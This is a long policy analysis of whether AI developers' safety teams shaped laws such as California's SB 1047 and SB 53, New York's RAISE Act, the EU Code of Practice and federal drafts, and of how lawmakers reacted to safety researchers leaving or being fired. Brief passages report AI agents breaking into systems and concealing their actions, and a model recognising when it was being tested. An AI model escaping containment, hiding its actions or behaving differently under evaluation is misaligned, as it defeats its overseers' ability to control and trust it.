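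Yew and Judge relied mainly on what companies have written, which can prove that a company made an argument, but not that an official accepted it or that a rule became weaker as a result. They also say that the techniques may still protect people, so their case doesn't depend on the safety work being fake.

The companies may also be right about the science. OpenAI's Astra could often tell when it was being tested, so a law that mandated a particular test in 2024 might now require a useless one. A company can reasonably trust a test enough to take precautions after a bad result but not enough to want it written into law, because the company can replace a poor test in weeks, while a legislature may need years.

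This reply is a better argument for flexible laws than for no laws. A legislature could require developers to test for certain dangers and publish the results, and let a regulator choose the tests. Amodei's objection to legislating "too prescriptively" is compatible with such a law. Voluntary policies are easy to revise, but this is also a weakness, because companies can loosen their commitments, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have.

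Ball, writing a few months before Yew and Judge, gave a different reason to be wary of government control. He argued that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many groups besides developers, including schools, health care companies, lawyers and the media, whose interests AI may threaten. He added that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed AI companies using policy to affect competition, which is consistent with his view. But Ball's argument is about who should oversee developers, and it doesn't address whether developers use safety work to escape oversight.

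By September 2026 the leading developers were publicly asking for caution, and several former insiders questioned their motives. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, presents critics' opinions rather than research findings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present dangers such as military uses of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, said the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought the companies were trying to attract investors and using safety to keep out smaller competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed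 to that company's recent pause in training.

Shoker and Kokotajlo both suspect the companies of diverting attention. Shoker thinks existential risk is crowding out other problems, while Kokotajlo fears that nobody will act on existential risk itself. Such suspicions are hard to disprove because they can fit almost anything a company says about safety. Officials who already distrust the industry could therefore read a new safety team as further proof of bad faith.

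Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models developers submit voluntarily. He said companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency and were instead planning to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators. His former job may incline him towards the agency, but his current employer, Transluce, has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and could gain from such private arrangements. Amodei has called for mandatory testing, which partly contradicts Stosz's claim. Companies put many of their requests to legislators in writing, so researchers can check claims like Stosz's against the letters and amendments.

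## Which companies got what they asked for in AI laws

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, drew the fullest set of company letters on an AI bill. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test their models for dangerous capabilities and keep a way to shut the models down. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all wrote to legislators that summer, so their requests can be compared with the outcome.

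### Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it listed, and might support it if the legislature made only some. Above all, Anthropic didn't want the state to dictate what a safety plan contained or to punish a company before any harm had occurred. The committee amended the bill about three weeks later. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was "halfway" between the original and the version it had suggested. The right-hand column below relies on Anthropic's reading of the amended bill.

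| Anthropic's request | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, penalise only a missing or ignored plan, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower penalties, but the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm |
| Let the quality of a company's plan affect its liability after a catastrophe | Included |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Division abolished, but some of its powers moved to another state agency |
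| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | No change |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | No change |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | No change |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a statement quoted by CoinGeek, he acknowledged that the company hadn't got everything it wanted and called it a world leader in both innovation and safety. This is unusually direct evidence that a legislator connected a company's safety reputation with changes to a bill. But Wiener was also defending a compromise to his allies, and naming a company they respected helped him do that.

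Other companies were pressing Wiener too. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described the amendments as concessions to the industry in general, and he had been collecting comments since the previous September. General opposition could explain why the bill became weaker, but it doesn't explain as well why the new text tied liability to the quality of a safety plan. Anthropic had proposed that change, so it probably influenced the clause.

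Anthropic's technical experience was less persuasive on the reporting deadline, which the two imaginary companies in the opening example also wanted the senator to change. Anthropic argued from its work deploying models that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident, but the legislature kept the deadline.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Anthropic had told him that it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but wasn't certain, while the bill's opponents had been much clearer about what they wanted.

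OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because it had the expertise to deal with national security risks. Wiener replied that the company hadn't criticised a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A Meta executive quoted in Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* objected more specifically to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to the burden on open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment.

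The bill's opponents all got the veto, but Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Opponents had made a similar complaint about use, which Fortune (2024) reported in July. His point about size would have brought smaller developers under the law, which start-ups and their investors didn't want. It also went against Anthropic, which had told him that the bill's thresholds would largely spare smaller companies.

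Governors don't always give their real reasons, and many people besides AI companies were asking for a veto. Representative Zoe Lofgren opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener for the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), and Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation also opposed it. OpenAI cited both women in its letter. Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce also urged a veto. On the other side, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry, but nobody can say how much that campaign affected the result.

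The veto is some evidence against the idea that safety staff bring influence. OpenAI had lost the leaders of its Superalignment team three months before it sent its letter. Meta hadn't yet published a frontier safety framework, and Andreessen Horowitz was an investor with no frontier models of its own. All three got the outcome they wanted, while Anthropic got about half the changes it requested to a bill that never took effect.

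### How company frameworks became legal duties

SB 1047's main idea survived the veto. In its July letter, Anthropic compared the bill's safety plans to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and said that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish such documents. Senator Scott Wiener used the resemblance to argue for the bill. His office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* presented it as a way to put into law commitments that the largest companies had already made.

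This looks like influence by example. Wiener's bill already required safety plans when he introduced it, five months before Anthropic requested its amendments, so Anthropic's letter can't be the reason for that requirement. It is less clear that he copied the companies, because he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, the same month that Anthropic published its first framework. Wiener and Anthropic could both have taken the idea from the same safety researchers.

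After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". The endorsement came only days before the final vote, so it could have affected the vote but probably not the text.

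The text of SB 53 nevertheless looks a lot like what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Under that proposal, developers would publish a plan and choose what went into it, and the state would enforce honesty about the plan. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability for the damage. SB 53 includes the duties to publish and to be honest but creates no new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic had called liability the core of its proposal because it would give companies a financial reason to write a good plan. California adopted the parts that were least burdensome for developers, so the law is easier on Anthropic than the one it proposed.

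SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic asked for the 15-day deadline in 2024 and didn't get it. The company may have persuaded somebody since then, but California could also have taken the number from the EU's AI Act, which already had a 15-day limit for reporting most serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

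New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents in its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating a version closer to California's law. Hochul's version cut the maximum fines the legislature had approved from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Companies that wanted a weaker law got a fair amount of what they wanted, though they didn't stop it from passing.

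Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three state laws. The company supported them, but he doesn't identify a clause or a vote that it changed.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, made companies' safety frameworks a way of complying with the AI Act. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and companies were among roughly a thousand participants. Providers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter agree to write a framework and follow it. They also agree to give the people responsible for serious risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. This comes closer to regulating safety staffing than the American laws do, although the code sets no minimum number of staff.

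Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the AI Act, but it must still show compliance with the Act in some other way. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It was also the company that didn't respond when Olson published an estimate of its safety staff, so a developer may accept safety duties without saying much about who will carry them out.

A company can't as easily ignore its framework once a law requires the company to follow it, but it can still rewrite it. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a major change must publish the new version and explain why. If Anthropic loosens a commitment, as it did in February 2026, it also loosens part of its own legal duty. Safety staff write much of these frameworks and carry out the tests they describe, so the frameworks are probably the main way their work has affected the law. But all 16 companies that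 made the Seoul promise could offer legislators a framework to copy, whatever the size of their safety teams.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's requests changed over two years. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 partly met this request by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own.

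By 2026 the dispute in California had moved to independent auditing, the subject of SB 813 and AB 1405. OpenAI dropped its opposition to four state bills in the second week of September, according to AI Central, and Newsom signed two of them on 9 September, creating the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, announced the company's support at about the same time Newsom's office announced the signing.

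OpenAI's support came after the legislature had passed the bill, too late to win any votes, though it may have made Newsom's decision easier. But OpenAI seems to have changed its position more than lawmakers changed the law to suit it, so a list of bills that the company "supported" would overstate its influence.

### The federal proposals

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The most detailed bipartisan proposal was a 269-page draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and have licensed auditors check every six months that they were following it. Fines could reach $1 million per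 violation per day. Developers would still hire the auditors themselves.

In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how developers build models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add federal preemption to a defence bill also failed. Amodei had publicly opposed the ten-year freeze, but his opposition can hardly have decided a vote with a margin of 98.

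OpenAI supports the Obernolte–Trahan draft and a proposal on catastrophic risks from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, which was still unfinished in September. Lehane summed up the company's position as "Whatever we can get through", NDTV Profit reported. If Congress passes either one, OpenAI will be able to claim a success, but it will be hard to tell what the company changed because its position is so flexible.

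No leading developer has asked for the much stricter measures in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a system in which independent evaluators would assess developers and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could act alone. The bill would override state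 rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Anthropic's draft borrowed language from SB 53, which uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The figures help define the risks a developer has to assess under SB 53, but in the draft they limit when the government may stop a model. A regulator that was 40 percent sure a model could cause such a disaster in two years would have good reason to demand an assessment, but might not be able to convince a judge that the danger was imminent.

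Six weeks later, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation that would give the government considerably more power. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
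3. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period would limit the use of much more capable models to improve their successors.
5. The law would slow the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the fifth principle, the government could stop training or deployment when a model passed certain capability limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, whereas Anthropic's October draft would have replaced several kinds of state rule. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The October draft is consistent with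 that statement only if the draft counts as a strong law.

Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and said that Anthropic had done more than its competitors, but he thought that a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was stronger. He was more critical after Amodei published the principles. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that Anthropic had used its influence to support exactly one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things in the essay. That overstates the difference between the bill and the essay, since the draft included testing and independent evaluation. But he sensibly suggested that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

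That test will have to wait for the new Congress, because any bill that hasn't passed by the end of the current one in January will lapse. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed on AI. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

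### Whether companies with more safety staff did better

| Company | Request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amend SB 1047 | About half of its changes, then a veto |
| Anthropic | Pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | All three became law |
| Anthropic | Pass its own federal draft | No law |
| OpenAI | Stop SB 1047 and leave frontier models to the federal government | A veto, but three states later passed laws |
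| OpenAI | Count federal or European commitments as compliance in California | Partly granted, for incident reports |
| OpenAI | Stop four California bills, until it changed position in September 2026 | At least two became law |
| OpenAI | Pass the Obernolte–Trahan draft | No law |
| Meta | Stop SB 1047 | A veto |
| Meta | Avoid the EU code's duties | Free of the code, but still subject to the AI Act |
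| Google | Concerns about SB 1047 | A veto |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Stop SB 1047 | A veto |
| Nvidia | No new federal rules for the most serious AI risks | No law |

Anthropic was the only one of the four companies in Olson's column with a separately published staff estimate, and it has the best record on state laws. But it did better partly because it asked for laws that legislators already wanted to pass. It doesn't have that advantage in Congress, where the chipmaker Nvidia has so far got what it wanted. Nvidia's chief executive thinks market forces will make AI companies safe enough.

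The table also favours companies that oppose new laws, because a bill is easier to stop than to pass. Changes to a bill's text are a fairer measure of influence, and Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 are the clearest example. Even in that case, the effect of the company's safety staff is hard to separate from that of its willingness to negotiate. OpenAI's letter contained no proposed amendments for Wiener to accept.

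Following one company over time removes some of these differences, but it doesn't support the idea that safety staffing increases influence either. OpenAI got the veto a few months after its Superalignment team broke up. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and Illinois still passed the law Anthropic supported that year.

### Money, public opinion and accidents

Lobbying budgets could instead explain which companies got what they asked for. Meta spent about 1.6 times as much on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Its success in avoiding a federal law is consistent with that higher spending, but the comparison leaves out whatever Meta spent in California in 2024.

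Campaign money has so far favoured lighter regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour that approach. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. On these early totals, Leading the Future has more than six times as much money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the act, but in a weaker form, so both money and votes may have influenced the outcome.

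Most voters were at least uneasy about AI before the accidents of 2026. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. This could help explain why the Senate voted by such a large margin against freezing state laws, but not why California chose 15 days and New York 72 hours, because hardly any voters have an opinion about that.

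The break-ins by AI agents explain some events better than others. OpenAI cited them when it called for mandatory national rules, and it changed its position on the California bills in the same week. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Obernolte–Trahan draft all came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Thune said later that month that he had been working on his proposal "for quite a while", so he probably started before the disclosure too. Amodei's June essay, in which he moved from supporting transparency to mandatory testing, also came before it. He attributed the change largely to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed security experts. Anthropic's researchers helped to establish what the model could do, so safety work may have influenced the company's own policy, even where its influence on legislators is hard to show.

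### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Critics suggest that large AI companies support safety laws because the laws put their competitors at a disadvantage. AI Central argues that audits, embedded evaluators and legal duties require lawyers and compliance staff, which large developers can afford more easily than their competitors. It adds that developers who release their models' weights may have no central organisation where an evaluator could work. Members of the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, had similarly warned that SB 1047 would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more dependent on proprietary ones.

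When AI companies discussed working together on safety in September 2026, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he would distrust any request for an exemption from competition law. He thought the companies wanted barriers to entry and called this "moat digging". OpenAI said it didn't need an exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption anyway, and it went into the annual defence bill, according to NDTV Profit, which cited a person familiar with the matter.

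Supporters of safety laws reply that small companies are exempt. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Wiener dismissed as nonsense the charge that it would concentrate power. The framework behind Anthropic's federal draft would not require a start-up with ten employees to hire an auditor because, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or they spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

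Among companies above an exemption's threshold, larger ones still have an advantage. Suppose complying with a law costs $10 million a year. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2 percent of it on compliance. Anthropic, with annual revenue of about $68 billion at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.015 percent. The smaller developer's share would be more than 130 times as large. Still, a cost of 2 percent of revenue is unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

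The history of SB 1047 is also hard to reconcile with the charge. Meta, Google and OpenAI all objected to the bill, though they were among the incumbents it would supposedly have protected. The argument about open models is better, but it applies mainly to loose groups of volunteers. Meta has released open models and has offices where an evaluator could work before a release. Nobody can recall copies of an open model once it is released, so a law that lets the government withdraw a dangerous model would affect open developers of any size differently from closed ones.

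Large developers have more to gain from a weak national law that overrides stricter state ones. It would lower their costs without shutting out competitors, and a developer with no safety staff would benefit as much as Anthropic. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulators can't reliably predict what a new model will do. They worry that testing models one by one could therefore give companies another kind of protection, letting them continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Amodei's November proposal would give companies less protection than that in court, because developers that followed the new rules would remain liable for harm under existing law.

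## What lawmakers did after safety staff left or spoke out

When safety staff quit or lose their jobs, the sudden change can help show whether staffing affects how officials treat a company. Most of the known cases are from OpenAI, because it has closed several safety teams since 2024 and many of the people who left have publicly explained why.

A legislator who reads a safety employee's resignation letter may trust the company less, which would reduce its influence. Or she may decide that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, and want stricter rules for every developer.

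### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and the company closed the team the same week. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their AI safety concerns who had recently left. They included Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI had fired in April over alleged leaks. More people left over the summer.

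*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's August estimate that about 16 people remained of the 30 or so who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he made the estimate as an outsider. He also said that some Superalignment researchers had only moved to other teams.

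On 22 July, nine weeks after the team closed, four Democratic senators and one independent asked Altman whether OpenAI would keep its 20 percent computing pledge. Altman replied on 1 August that OpenAI would give at least that share to safety efforts across the whole company. The original pledge was for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, but under Altman's wording, screening ChatGPT for abuse might count too. He could therefore say yes without giving alignment researchers any more computing power, and the senators couldn't measure the share themselves.

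Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI at about the same time. According to Press Herald (2024), he cited a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of the GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May release date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July about the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent another letter a week later, citing both a newspaper report of insiders' warnings and Altman's 2023 Senate testimony about safety testing. According to The Verge, they wrote that they were asking how OpenAI protected whistleblowers because of the "discrepancy" between the company's public comments and its reported actions.

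The letters mostly responded to what former staff alleged, rather than to how many had left. Kokotajlo's estimate of the departures appeared on 26 August, after all the letters had been sent. The clearest exception was the question about computing power, which concerned the safety team's resources.

On 17 September William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team in February, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let hundreds of its engineers steal its most advanced models.

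Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to California state senator Wiener in August that OpenAI's complaints about SB 1047 "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was in some sense a betrayal of a 2022 plan in which companies would make voluntary commitments about dangerous capabilities and legislators would use those commitments as a template. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it about three weeks later.

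OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left the company. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. Lawmakers don't seem to have responded with letters like those they sent that summer, perhaps because a presidential election was two weeks away.

### The departures of February 2026

Several people left AI companies in one week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, and two of xAI's founders left too. The xAI founders posted friendly farewells, so Tech Brew's *One exit after another* oversimplified when it described the common theme as safety staff leaving over ethical concerns. Anthropic also pointed out that Sharma had not been its head of safety. A legislator who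 relied on headlines could have greatly overestimated Anthropic's loss.

OpenAI also dissolved its seven-person Mission Alignment team, which was supposed to keep AGI development true to the company's founding aim of benefiting humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said the research was "wrapping up" and became OpenAI's "chief futurist". The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

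The campaign group Demand Progress used Beiermeister's dismissal to argue for state regulation in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). But none of the February news appears to have led to a congressional letter as prominent as those of 2024.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew the largest reaction of any departure, though he wasn't on the safety staff. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he had considered a safety job at Anthropic but decided that taking it would still make him "complicit in the race". His exit did not change the number of safety staff at either company.

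Safety staff made Coxon's warning more believable. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models relatively low-risk. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior people inside AI companies tend to worry more. This support from Anthropic's own experts made Coxon hard to dismiss as a lone crank, though some officials might trust the company more because its staff could say such things openly.

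Members of both parties responded within a day. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, as saying he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called it "exhibit number 739" for an AI kill switch bill he supported. By the end of the week, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had asked the Speaker for a special session on AI. The Korea Times reports that lawmakers who seldom take a strong part in AI debates also reacted.

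The effect on legislation is less clear. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing three senators with very different views onto one bill. Thune had already been working on his bill with Cruz and Klobuchar since at least July, though Coxon may have hurried them. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week, but Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law by December.

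A stronger push for the Senate AI bill wasn't necessarily bad for developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. OpenAI supported the senators' proposal, so greater demand for regulation could have helped the company get something it wanted.

The break-ins by AI agents are the main complication in this case. In the same week, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. Blumenthal sent his own letter after new reporting on how the agents had concealed their actions (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*). Trahan mentioned researchers resigning and models "breaking out of their labs" in the same sentence. The breach also contributed to Coxon's decision to resign (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to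 safety*, 2026), so it may have caused both the resignation and part of the response that people attribute to the resignation.

When Sharma resigned, he gave a dramatic warning in February, before the summer's break-ins, and Congress did little. After Coxon gave one in September, members of both parties called for new rules. This suggests that the break-ins made officials more receptive, but the comparison is rough because Coxon also accused two companies by name and had senior colleagues supporting him.

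Four weeks after resigning, Coxon testified to the New York City Council, along with Kokotajlo and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited Coxon to testify in support of a package of AI bills that she already wanted to pass. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after her office warned that they could face subpoenas. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, while OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. Graham could answer technical questions about dangerous capabilities, which gave Anthropic's safety staff a visible role, but the council heard from all four companies.

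### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. One of the paper's reporters then named them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the breach from outside. He wrote that the company told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

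OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired safety researchers had described in an open letter. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. People use disappearing messages to leak secrets but also to keep ordinary conversations private, and outsiders have little to check afterwards.

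The researchers replied that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. In their letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring and to continue working with outside safety groups. The company said it agreed with both.

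"Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said on the day of the first report (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). Four weeks later, he and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

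Casar and 28 other members had already written to OpenAI on 10 August, 20 days after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). More members signed that letter than signed the October letter about the dismissals, and they responded sooner. But the October letter came five days before the midterm elections, when many members were busy campaigning, so the difference in signatures may not mean much.

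The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reports that Casar sent similar demands to Anthropic in August, with 22 members signing. After both companies replied, he told each in the same words that it was "not treating these cybersecurity incidents with the seriousness required", according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. He seems to have shown Anthropic little leniency for its reputation for safety.

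The table below includes departures that drew no prominent official response, so that it isn't limited to cases that attracted attention. Those entries are less certain than the others because officials may have asked questions privately or in letters that few people noticed.

| Event | Official response | Time elapsed | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, April 2024 | None prominent | – | OpenAI's reasons were unclear to outsiders |
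| Superalignment team closes, May 2024 | Letters from members of both parties, then Senate testimony | 9–12 weeks for the letters, 4 months for the testimony | Reports of rushed tests and restrictive exit agreements |
| AGI Readiness team closes, October 2024 | None prominent | – | Presidential election two weeks later |
| Beiermeister's dismissal and the February exits, 2026 | None prominent | – | Mixed or disputed reasons for leaving |
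| Coxon resigns, September 2026 | Calls for new rules from both parties, then New York City testimony | 1 day for the first calls, 4 weeks for the testimony | Agent break-ins and bills already in progress |
| OpenAI fires three researchers, reported October 2026 | Casar's statement, then a letter from 20 House Democrats | Same day for the statement, 4 weeks for the letter | Continuing questions about the break-ins |

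Officials responded most when insiders made specific accusations and there was already another reason to ask questions. The size of the loss doesn't explain their responses. OpenAI closed a seven-person team in February with little official reaction, while one resignation from outside the safety staff prompted calls for a special session of the House.

### Protection for insiders

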